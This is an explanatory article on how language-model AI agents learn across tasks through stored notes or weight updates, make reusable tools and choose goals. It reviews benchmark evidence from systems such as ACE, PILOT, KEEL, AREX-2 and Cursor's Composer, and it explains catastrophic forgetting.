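# AI agents that learn from experience, make their own tools and set their own goals: what the evidence shows

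## What an AI agent is and what it means for one to learn, make tools and set goals

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task by acting, checking the result and deciding what to do next. Computer scientists have used the word for many kinds of programs for decades, but in the 2020s it has mostly come to mean one built around a *language model*, a neural network trained to predict text. People can prompt such a model to reason, write code and issue commands, and suitable software can run those commands on a real computer. Programmers were early adopters of agents and use them for jobs such as finding and repairing faults in programs.

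People often credit agents with three further abilities: improving with experience, building their own tools and choosing their own goals. Each phrase can describe something modest or something remarkable, and the two are easy to confuse, so definitions matter more here than usual.

### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose an online shop turns away customers born on 29 February, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a job. The software sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available commands, a note about its working folder and the developer's message. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for an action, such as a search for every line of code that handles birth dates. The software runs the search, adds the result to the end of the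 prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

The model's next reply contains a request to open a file, and the one after that contains a request to edit it. The agent then runs the shop's tests, and one fails because the edited code accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. The agent adds the failure message to the prompt, as it does with every result. The model proposes a better edit, and the tests pass. The loop ends because the next reply contains only a message that the bug is fixed, with no request for action.

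The *harness* is the software that runs the model's actions, supplies the text the model reads and stores its files. The text available to the model at a given moment is its *context*. Every model has a context window, which is the limit on how much text it can handle in one call, and a job with hundreds of actions can fill it. When the window is nearly full, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version and continues, so an agent can lose detail even in the middle of a task.

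People use the term "harness" loosely. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) tries to define it by four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself; active management of the context; and at least one check or limit that does not depend on the model's obedience. The loop distinguishes an agent from a text generator that answers once and stops, and nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported without the check. De Macedo explicitly leaves learning off the list, so a program can fully qualify as an agent without getting better at its task through experience.

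### Why nothing carries over by itself

That is the default. A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that training sets, and they normally stay fixed when the model is used. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. While the weights are fixed, the function is too, so reading new text doesn't change it, and the model is the same after the leap-year job as it was before.

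Even during the job, the model relied on the harness for a record of earlier steps. Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless, meaning that each one carries the conversation so far so that the server need not store it. The model had information about the failed test at step nine only because the harness sent it the failure message again.

Suppose that the next morning the developer reports that the shop's age check for wine orders also goes wrong on leap days. If the harness has saved nothing, the agent will have to find the date code again and may well propose the same faulty edit. According to the manual that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code, its coding agent, each session begins with a fresh context window. Two kinds of file carry information from one session to the next. People write files of instructions, such as which tests to run before saving a change. The model writes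 notes on corrections, preferences and ongoing work, and the harness loads an index of those notes (at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes) at the start of every later conversation. An agent's *persistent state* consists of files like these and any other files and saved procedures that the harness keeps from one task to the next.

### The update rule

So experience can leave a lasting mark in two places, the weights and the persistent state. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark for agents doing linked professional assignments, put both into one line:

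$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ for the persistent state, and $e_n$ for the experience available to learn from, which consists of the agent's actions, their results and any feedback on them. $U_n$ is the procedure that turns this experience into a change. It can be a training run on thousands of machines or a line of code that appends a sentence to a text file. The index counts updates rather than tasks because an agent may revise its notes several times during one task, or only once after many.

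If the shop's software supplier collects the records of many repairs and trains the model on them, $\theta$ changes. The lesson about leap years then sits somewhere in the weights, and the model can apply it with no reminder in its context. If the agent instead writes itself a note ("dates: check century years such as 1900"), $\theta$ stays as it was and the rule shrinks to

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

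The second case counts as learning even though the model does not change. *Memento-Skills* (2026) treats the model and what the harness retrieves for it as a single learner, because the agent's behaviour depends on both. A new note can therefore change that behaviour while every weight stays the same. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of agency in general, placing it in the coupling of a model with its surroundings rather than in the model alone.

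Most agents in use learn, if they learn at all, by this second route, because retraining is expensive and complicated. A bad lesson is also easier to remove from a text file, where anyone can delete the line, than from the weights, where there is no comparable way to find it. A system can use both routes. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) describes one that updates its memory of strategies quickly, for immediate reuse, and adjusts its weights less often, using selected records of past runs.

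An agent can also improve its update procedure. For example, it might notice that its notes record fixes but never causes, and adopt a rule to record both, which changes how every later update works. Zhao and colleagues reserve the term *recursive self-improvement* for retained changes like this, which make the system better at producing further improvements. An agent that only adds notes under a fixed rule does not qualify, even if the notes are useful.

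### What counts as each ability

*Learning from experience*, or continual learning, means getting better over a sequence of tasks by using earlier experience, without losing earlier abilities. An agent can lose abilities when training on new material overwrites what its weights stored before, or when a misleading note makes it worse at tasks it used to do well.

The agent in the example corrected its edit after reading the failure message, but the correction existed only in the context of that one job. People would ordinarily call this learning from a mistake, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as learning only if it persists. Searching longer or sampling more answers can improve the reply to a single query, but it usually leaves the system as it was. In the notation above, $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$ and $s_{n+1} = s_n$. The leap-year correction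 becomes learning if the agent keeps it and does the wine-order job better as a result.

Both halves of that condition are necessary. An agent can fill a folder with notes and gain nothing from them, so stored notes are evidence of storage only. Later work can also become easier because the environment has changed. The repaired date code, for example, is still in the shop's software the next morning and makes the next job easier. Zhao and colleagues count such things as part of the environment, separate from the agent's state. A rough test is to bring in a different agent with no history. If it benefits just as much from yesterday's repair, the benefit is not evidence that yesterday's agent learned.

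A tool is best defined narrowly, as a piece of executable code that an agent can call to do something. In Codex, each tool on the list has a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The tool for running commands, for instance, takes the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Developers normally write this list. An agent *makes a tool* when it adds to the list, or does something equivalent, by producing code that it can call again on different inputs.

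Agents write code constantly, but most of it is one-off code rather than a tool. To find the leap-year fault, the agent might write ten lines that try 29 February 2004 on the sign-up form, run them once and discard them. If it rewrites them as a checker that takes any form and any list of dates, and then uses the checker on the sign-up form, the wine orders and the gift vouchers, it has made a tool. Some cases are less clear, such as a script copied and altered five times, but the main criterion is reuse. Hou and colleagues use the broader word *skill* for much of what agents save in this way, meaning a saved package of written instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with code included. A page of advice on testing date fields can therefore be a skill without being a tool.

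*Setting a goal* means pursuing a self-chosen goal, one that the agent selects or invents and that no person specified. Breaking an assigned goal into steps does not meet this definition. For example, Codex has a built-in planning tool that the model uses to list and revise its steps, such as reproducing a fault, finding the function to change, changing it and running the tests. No person dictated those steps, and choosing them well may take ingenuity, but they serve the developer's request and would have no purpose if the developer withdrew it.

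The distinction is harder to see in research, where the steps can be very large. Zhao and colleagues distinguish an agent that receives a research problem and works out its own sub-questions, experiments and checks from one that also decides which problems deserve attention. Only the second sets goals in the sense meant here. An instruction like "find something in this program worth improving" falls in between, because a person decides where to look and sets the standard, while the agent picks the target. It seems fairest to treat such cases as partial goal-setting and to say how much the instruction left open.

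Under the definition, a goal is an agent's own if nobody specified it, which an observer can check. Researchers have built *autotelic agents*, which generate goals for themselves and learn by pursuing them. Those goals count even though people designed the machinery that generates them. A stricter standard might exclude every goal an agent has, because people wrote the text the model learned from and designed its training, but it would also exclude most human goals, given the influence of upbringing and schooling.

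### Three agents with one ability each

Nothing in these definitions makes one ability depend on another, as three imaginary agents at the online shop show.

The note-taker works on bugs the developers assign, using the tools they gave it. After each job it records what it found, and by spring it makes fewer mistakes than it did in winter. It has never written reusable code or chosen its own work.

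The toolmaker also does only what the developers assign. On a big job, it first builds the tools it needs, such as the date checker, and calls each one dozens of times that day. At midnight the harness deletes everything. The next day the agent builds the same checker from scratch, and does it no better or faster than before.

The self-starter receives no assignments. Each morning it looks over the shop's software and chooses a project, such as speeding up the search page or writing a history of the returns policy. It uses the standard tools and keeps no record of its work, so it may choose the same project two days in a row.

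Real systems often combine these abilities, and toolmaking and learning partly overlap by nature. A tool kept for the next task is a change in persistent state, so if it makes later work go better, the agent has both made a tool and learned. Zhao and colleagues arrange the abilities of learning agents in cumulative tiers, with the choice of research goals at the top and every lower tier as a precondition. This makes sense as a ranking of how accomplished a research agent is, but it could mislead people assessing evidence. Someone who sees the self-starter choose a goal every day might credit it with all the lower abilities, even though it has learned nothing.

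### Benchmarks and control conditions

Researchers usually use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, to find out what an agent can do. De Macedo notes that the software that runs the tasks and collects the scores is often called a "harness" too, but in what follows the word always means the software around the model. A benchmark score shows how many tasks an agent completed, but rarely shows why it succeeded or failed.

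Suppose an agent that keeps notes solves 40 of the first hundred tasks on a benchmark and 55 of the second hundred. It may have learned, or the second hundred may have been easier. Telling which requires a *control condition*, a comparison run that differs only in the thing under investigation. To test learning across tasks, Zhao and colleagues reset the harness to its initial knowledge before each task and hold the model, tasks, feedback and budgets fixed. A run in which the agent keeps its earlier experience is *stateful*, and one in which it starts each task afresh is *stateless*. If the stateless agent also goes from 40 to 55, the notes made no difference. If it goes from 40 to 45, the notes account for about ten of the fifteen extra tasks, though a single run gives only a rough estimate because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A thorough test also repeats some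 old tasks at the end to check that the agent has kept its earlier abilities.

The natural control for toolmaking is to remove the tools the agent made and keep its time and computing budget the same. The agent can still write one-off code, so any drop in its score measures how much reusing the tools helped. Self-chosen goals are much harder to test because there is no agreed way to score success when no person specified the aim. However, an experimenter can vary the instructions and check whether the agent's goals change with them. If changing one example in the prompt switches the agent's goal from writing a history of the returns policy to writing poetry, much of the goal came from the prompt.

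## Learning by keeping notes: agents whose model stays fixed

An agent whose weights never change can still improve if the harness saves something useful from each job and shows it to the model at the right time. Most such systems follow the same cycle. The harness records a *trajectory*, the log of everything the model read, reasoned and did in one run, together with the results. A language model, often the one that did the work, reads the log and extracts a lesson. The harness stores the lesson, retrieves it when a similar task arrives, and lets the model revise it afterwards.

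### One lesson, from failure to reuse

The leap-year bug at the imaginary online shop illustrates the whole cycle. The trajectory includes the faulty edit that accepted 29 February 1900, the failure message and the edit that worked. When the job ends, the harness passes the trajectory to the model and prompts it for advice that would have saved time. The model writes: "Before changing a date check, test 29 February in both 1900 and 2000. Only the second date existed." The harness files the note under date checks.

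The developer's report about the age check for wine orders arrives the next morning. The harness searches the notes for words from the report, finds this note and adds it to the context before the model takes its first action. The model tests both years, sees which one the code gets wrong and corrects the code on its first attempt. The harness then records that the note helped.

The cycle can fail at any step. Suppose the model had written "century years have no 29 February". That lesson fits the failed test, but 2000 was a leap year, so an agent following the note would refuse wine to every customer born on 29 February 2000. The agent can also miss a correct note by searching for the wrong words.

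Real notes are often simpler. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, ran agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. After an agent put a bowl on a fridge, the model condensed a log of the whole episode into about three pieces of advice. One was to check countertops and tables first, because bowls and cups are usually there.

Extracting a lesson also requires some way to tell whether the run succeeded, and outside a benchmark there may be no answer key. In *Mem2Evolve*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to mark each run as a success or a failure and add a critique. Their system then writes general guidelines from the successes, and it writes pairs of a mistake and its fix from the failures. If the language model marks a failed run as a success, the system can write a guideline that recommends the mistake.

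### From Reflexion to an editable playbook

Two systems from 2023, Reflexion and ExpeL, set the pattern. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Reflexion writes and stores a critique after a failed attempt to improve later ones, while ExpeL extracts reusable lessons from both successful and failed attempts. ExpeL's lessons have to make sense on other tasks, which makes them more useful but also riskier than Reflexion's critiques, which stay close to the task that produced them.

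Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that an agent's accuracy can drop suddenly when the model rewrites all its accumulated notes after each task. They observed this in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email. At step 60, the system's notes contained 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

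Their own system, ACE, never rewrites the whole collection. It keeps a *playbook*, a list of separate entries, each holding one strategy, fact or common mistake. Every entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often it has helped and how often it has misled. A single model plays three roles in turn. As Generator it attempts the task and marks which entries were useful or harmful. As Reflector it studies the trajectory and draws out lessons, and as Curator it turns those lessons into a few proposed entries. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, merges them into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) gives the update as a formula, which in the notation of the previous section comes to

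$$s_{n+1} = \text{merge}(s_n, \Delta_n)$$

where $s_n$ is the playbook after $n$ updates and $\Delta_n$ the small set of edits drawn from the latest trajectory. In the shop example, $\Delta_n$ would be one new line about 1900 and 2000, and every older line would stay word for word as it was.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. In the online test, the agent updated its playbook only after attempting each task, so it was never scored on a task it had already learned from. Averaged over four measures of completion, the agent scored 42.4% without a playbook, 56.1% when it started with an empty one, and 59.5%, its best online score, when it started with one built on separate training tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9%. The agent without a playbook is a control that carries nothing over between tasks, so these results are decent evidence of learning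 across tasks.

However, ACE depends heavily on feedback. In AppWorld, the agent gets feedback from whether its code runs or fails. On a task of labelling financial documents, where the environment provides no sign of an error, online accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the Reflector had access to the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it did not.

### Correcting a run while it is still going

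ACE learns after a run ends, so what it learns cannot help that run. In *PILOT in the Loop*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) split the agent into a worker that does the task and a supervisor that follows its progress from a separate context. Both use the same fixed model. The worker can report progress or stop to ask a question, and the supervisor can send guidance for the next turn or abort the run. In one task, the worker had to write a program for CoreWars, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. It spent over twenty minutes adjusting variants that kept ending in draws. The supervisor told it to find a published program and test that against the real opponents, and the adapted program met every required win rate. When the supervisor notices a procedure worth repeating or a mistake worth avoiding, it saves a skill or a note, which any worker that starts later loads.

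The supervisor seems to help even when nothing is saved from earlier tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, PILOT solved 71.9% with the model GLM-5.1 and 71.3% with Kimi-K2.6. The best single-agent harness solved 66.9% with each model.

The larger gains, of 14.6 and 12.4 points, come from a second experiment, which scored PILOT on the same tasks it had learned from. Each iteration was a complete pass through the benchmark, during which the supervisor could save skills and notes without seeing the grader's verdict. The experimenters then kept only the skills and notes from runs that passed, and started all the tasks again with the enlarged store. Over 20 iterations, PILOT's best pass rate rose from 66.3% to 80.9% with GLM-5.1 and from 68.5% to 80.9% with Kimi-K2.6.

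Doing better on a task after saving a procedure for it shows that storage and retrieval work. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would do better on new tasks, and the experiment held none out to test this. The figures are also best-so-far scores, which can rise through luck but never fall. The starting scores were lower than the 71.9% and 71.3% that PILOT had scored with a fresh store in the first experiment. Measured from those scores, the gains are 9.0 and 9.6 points, though the comparison is rough because the instructions differed.

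Repetition and luck probably don't explain everything. Under the same procedure with GLM-5.1, the OpenCode harness gained 7.9 points, and Pi, the harness PILOT is built on, gained only 2.3. PILOT's output per task also fell by 42.9% and 47.4% with the two models, as one would expect if the agent had stopped rediscovering procedures it had already saved.

### How a stored lesson does harm

*REM* (2026), which proposes a memory system for coding agents, observes that stored experience rarely compounds in practice. Some notes are useless, and others make the agent perform worse than if it had kept none.

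An overgeneralised lesson leaves out the conditions under which it holds, like the note that century years have no leap day. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 15 tasks in sequence on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. They compared notes distilled from each task alone with notes distilled from all the tasks so far. The notes from all the tasks accumulated overgeneralised entries about five times as fast, based on labels from a language model. Lessons can also be too narrow. When the researchers repeatedly gave an agent puzzles of a single type, it kept solving those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations.

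A stale belief is one that was true when the agent wrote it down but no longer holds. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows several runs of a video game called m0r0, in which the player brings two markers together. The horizontal move that does this on level 4 has the opposite effect on level 5, and the direction flips again on level 6. In all three runs with the model Opus 5, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5 and failed. The log from level 4 could not have exposed the error, because the belief was correct on that level.

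In two of the runs, the agent failed, saved a repair and later succeeded. It changed its saved script so that it had to supply the direction each time, and on level 6 it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent only corrected the stored value, which was wrong again on level 6.

Agents also copy past mistakes, because a record of what happened looks much like a recommendation. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call the general tendency "experience-following behavior". The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) cites their work in warning that errors spread through a memory that grows without limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues traced one such error in WebShop, a simulated online store. One saved workflow kept leading the agent to click to the next page of results when it should have clicked to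 buy, and deleting that workflow raised the pass rate.

### What repeated rewriting does

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's notes can go bad even when its experience is good. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They then showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it kept solving all of them, even after 50 rounds.

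This comparison is biased because it uses puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. The average success rate was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The 58.5% may still be a little high, because all 33 were puzzles the model could solve without notes. But the choice of puzzles can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the model had notes in both cases.

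Stronger models also have this problem. The researchers let a coding agent freely inspect, revise and delete its own notes over 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, its accuracy rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, so the notes still helped overall. Any peak identified afterwards is partly due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain falls this large. The length of the notes doesn't explain them either, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

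To find out which part of the update does the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes while it learned from the same puzzles in the same order:

| What the model may do with its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
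| Only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw trajectories and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting notes hurts performance, and so does letting faulty old lessons influence new ones. Deleting notes helps, but even the best note-writing method did worse than keeping the raw record, because the first summary already loses information.

Timing is part of the problem. On its own, the model needed 71 steps and 568 examples before its memory contained examples of all six puzzle types. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often combined different types into one lesson, although it could tell them apart.

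### Raw records or distilled advice

Storing trajectories as raw logs can work better than storing lessons drawn from them. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 79% with an ACE playbook and 90% with the full logs in its context. But on AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE did better than any form of raw log (74% against 70%). The advantage of raw logs also depends on the old tasks resembling the new ones.

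Hu and colleagues varied that. In ALFWorld, their agent first practised 200 easy tasks of the form "put X in Y" and then 200 harder ones, "put a clean X in Y". They ran a similar sequence in BabyAI, a grid world, where the agent first carried out simple actions on objects and doors and then searched for objects. One version of the agent stored full logs and the other stored distilled advice. Both used a fixed model, Qwen-Plus, and were tested on 100 new tasks of the harder kind.

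| Harder task | What the agent stored | No memory | Practised the harder task only | Practised the easier task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Full logs | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| ALFWorld | Distilled advice | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| BabyAI | Full logs | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| BabyAI | Distilled advice | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Extra experience with the easier task lowered the log-keeping agent's score by 9.5 points in ALFWorld and 7.5 in BabyAI, but raised the advice-keeping agent's by 6.5 and 9.0. A log from the easier ALFWorld task shows the agent taking an object, carrying it somewhere and putting it down. An agent that imitates this log skips the washing that the harder task requires. The log-keeping agent's success rate fell by 26.1 points on test tasks it had failed without memory, and held steady on those it could already do.

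In ALFWorld, the agent using logs lost its early lead and the two agents finished almost level. The agent using advice finished clearly ahead only in BabyAI. The study covers one pair of tasks in each environment, with two runs per condition, so gaps of a few points could be noise. Still, its results fit the findings of Zhang, Lin and colleagues. Detailed records work best when the next task is like the last one, and they mislead the agent when the similarity is only superficial.

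Keeping advice in external notes avoids the overwriting that retraining can cause, but an agent can still lose an ability because it no longer finds the right note. When Hu and colleagues stored every piece of advice as a separate entry, earlier practice in BabyAI added 15 points on the second task, but the score on the first task then fell by 10. The harness had not deleted any notes. The second task had filled the store with near-identical tips on searching a grid, and these crowded out the older notes whenever the agent looked something up.

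### Attempts to keep notes reliable

Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping raw episodes as evidence and writing lessons only with good reason. When they let agents choose, the agents mostly kept raw episodes and did better than agents that had to summarise every time. Turning summaries off altogether worked about as well. The researchers don't regard this as a lasting solution, because logs grow without limit and the agent can't read them all.

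Other proposals try to make lessons safer to use. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the evidence behind it, so the agent can check during a task whether the lesson applies. With such a link, the agent at the shop could see that its rule about century years was based on one failed test about 1900. *LifeMem* (2026) groups trajectories with similar structure, so a search is less likely to return irrelevant ones.

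*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes KEEL, a system that treats each statement in a saved skill as a provisional claim. KEEL confirms a claim when the agent uses it on a later task and passes the relevant checks. If direct evidence contradicts a claim, KEEL hides it from the agent, and a corrected version has to be added as a new claim. Much of the damage from repeated rewriting comes from mixing old and new wording, which KEEL avoids by keeping them separate.

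The test of KEEL scored agents on tasks they had not seen, whereas PILOT used repeated passes. It had 166 tasks in 20 families, ordered from easier to harder within each family. Agents got one attempt per task and could carry knowledge only to later tasks in the same family. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 44.0% of tasks without saved knowledge and 65.7% with KEEL. GPT-5.4 gained 4.2 points. Across the three models that Fan and colleagues compared in full, agents with KEEL scored an average of 11.9 points higher than agents without saved knowledge on the second through eighth tasks in a family.

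The notes raised the estimated cost per task with Opus 4.6 from $0.19 to $0.80, and an agent without notes might also improve if it could spend four times as much. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 37.3% to 28.9%. It may have misread the notes, written bad ones, or both.

### Whether this is really learning

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that keeping notes is not learning in the full sense. They compare the notes to a diary, where a person has to think to look up a lesson they could use anywhere if they had absorbed it. However many notes it has collected, an agent with a fixed model is still a novice at the start of each session.

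They also argue that the difference can affect performance. Suppose a field has $k$ concepts and a task consists of combining two of them, which gives $N = k(k-1)/2$ possible pairs. An agent with notes on $n$ of those pairs gets them right. On the rest it depends on the fixed model, which, with the help of retrieved examples, is right at most a fraction $\bar{\alpha}$ of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

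$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{\alpha}$$

To reach a target accuracy of $1-\delta$, it therefore needs

$$n \geq \frac{1-\delta-\bar{\alpha}}{1-\bar{\alpha}}\,N$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60% of unfamiliar pairs right and the target is 90%, the agent needs notes on at least 3,713 of the 4,950. If a simple rule governs how concepts combine, a suitable learner that updates its weights could learn the rule itself and so could need far fewer examples.

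The argument assumes that $\bar{\alpha}$ stays below the target. If the model can work out the rule from a few examples in its context, or if the rule is written explicitly in a note, the gap disappears. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that an agent's performance with its notes may improve substantially. They report no experiment with a leading model that compares the two kinds of learning using the same amount of computation.

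The usual reply is that an agent has learned if it performs better later, wherever the change is stored, and the definition in *Continual Learning Exam* allows this. By that standard the ACE and KEEL results count, since agents with notes did better on new tasks than agents without them. The reply is right about the system as a whole, which is what a user deals with. But the objection is right that the agent depends on its harness. An agent that learns through notes can use a lesson only when the harness finds it, and the BabyAI results showed that the right lesson can become harder to find as the store of notes grows.

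Xu and colleagues propose a test that would separate the two questions. An agent would meet concepts one at a time over many sessions, then face tasks that combine them, once with its notes and once without. The test would compare it with an agent that updates its weights on the same experience and budget. Without its notes, a fixed-model agent must perform as it did at the start. The researchers say that if it consistently matched the retrained agent when it had its notes, their claim about performance would be false in that field.

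## Learning by changing the model itself

The test that Xu, Dai and Zhang propose requires an agent that stores experience in its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, software calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the probability of the desired text, then adjusts the weights to make that text more likely. The same weights also support the model's other abilities, so learning something new can damage them.

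### Scores and self-written text

In *reinforcement learning*, the training signal is a score. Suppose an agent makes 16 separate attempts at the leap-year bug. Four pass the shop's tests and score 1, and the rest score 0. A common algorithm called GRPO, in the form that Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) use in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, credits each attempt with its score minus the group's average:

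$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $k$ is the number of attempts. The average is 0.25, so a passing attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and a failing one gets −0.25. Training makes the choices in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

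In *fine-tuning* on text, developers continue training the model on chosen examples, without needing a score. The model can write these examples itself. After fixing the bug, for instance, it could write twenty questions and answers about century years. Either method can change all the weights or only a small added set called a LoRA adapter. Developers can use either one in a laboratory before release or on records of real use.

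Developers routinely train agents with reinforcement learning before release. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that they now use about a million practice environments, and that large runs occupy more than 10,000 chips for weeks. Overall, this stage uses more computing than the initial training on web text. The developers of the Beam model used 6,144 chips for under four weeks of initial training, then about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, during which the model made over 100 million attempts.

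The model learns from experience in such a run, but the shop's developer gets a copy that has been trained only on other people's bugs.

### What AREX-2 keeps after a task

AREX-2, an agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a hard case because its developers describe it as self-improving. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AREX-2*, define self-improvement as turning more rounds of work on a task into a better solution. In each round the agent submits a solution, reads the feedback and decides what to change. If $s_t$ is the best score after $t$ rounds, the expected improvement over $T$ rounds is

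$$\mathbb{E}[s_T] - s_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[s_t - s_{t-1}]$$

To teach this, the researchers had a teacher agent work for hours on machine-learning and programming tasks. They kept whole runs that ended well, including the failed rounds. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to imitate the decisions that made progress, such as diagnosing a failure or changing strategy. (A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, or weights.) The failed rounds stayed in the model's context, but it was not trained to reproduce them.

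The trained agent kept improving when given more time. On 188 programming problems from Frontier-CS, its average best score rose from 54.4 after one hour to 70.7 after five, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours, at 44.7. AREX-2 also improved without a score to guide it. On BrowseComp, a set of web research questions, its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 84.0% as the average number of model calls per question rose from 47 to 143.

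Training accounts for only part of the trained model's performance. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, the untrained model won medals in 28.8% of cases. General written skills raised that to 41.2%, and task-specific skills with more rounds raised it to 68.2%. The trained model, with the same skills and number of rounds, reached 81.8%.

Qian and colleagues describe no update to the weights or the persistent state after a task ends, so AREX-2 would be no better prepared if it entered the same competition again the next day. All the lasting changes to its weights came from training before release, and the new part of that training used a teacher's experience rather than its own. The researchers name training on the model's own runs as a future step. Their agent refines its work within a task, which can be very useful, but they have not shown it learning from one task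 to the next. Its predecessor has the same limit. *AREX* (2026) uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for two loops of research and checking within a single query, a much weaker sense than the one Zhao and colleagues reserve for it.

### Training on real use

Developers usually learn from deployment in separate phases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how a company may collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and then release it. The model people are using does not change in the meantime.

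Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shortened this cycle to hours. It started with Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor then applied the method to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in each cycle the company collects billions of tokens from real sessions and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. It can do this as often as every five hours.

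In a comparison that served different versions to users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error, but a live comparison is better evidence than a rising training score. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company still used laboratory training for the later Composer 2.5, which it built from the open model Kimi K2.5 with further training on code and reinforcement learning in a simulated harness.

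Composer is the clearest case of a product whose model weights are updated from deployment, but it is one shared model that learns from a very large number of users. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches, so a single online shop could hardly train its own agent this way. *Airbnb's Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (ByteByteGo, 2026) reports that Airbnb's engineers fix narrow faults with small model updates and repeated evaluation, which is closer to patching software than to an agent learning on its own. *CLaaS* (2026), a research system, goes further by collecting an agent's live runs and training its model in the background.

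### How new training erases old abilities

Researchers call this kind of loss *catastrophic forgetting*. A model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the shop predicts delivery times by adding $a$ days if a parcel is heavy and $b$ days if it is going abroad. Heavy parcels going abroad take 6 days, and training has set $a = 3$ and $b = 3$.

The shop then trains the model on heavy domestic parcels, which take 5 days. Only $a$ affects these predictions, so training raises it to 5 and leaves $b$ unchanged. The model now predicts 8 days for a heavy parcel going abroad, which it used to predict correctly. Setting $a = 5$ and $b = 1$ would fit both kinds of parcel, but training didn't find that solution because it used only the new parcels.

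The traditional remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. It works, but the set of old examples grows as the model learns more.

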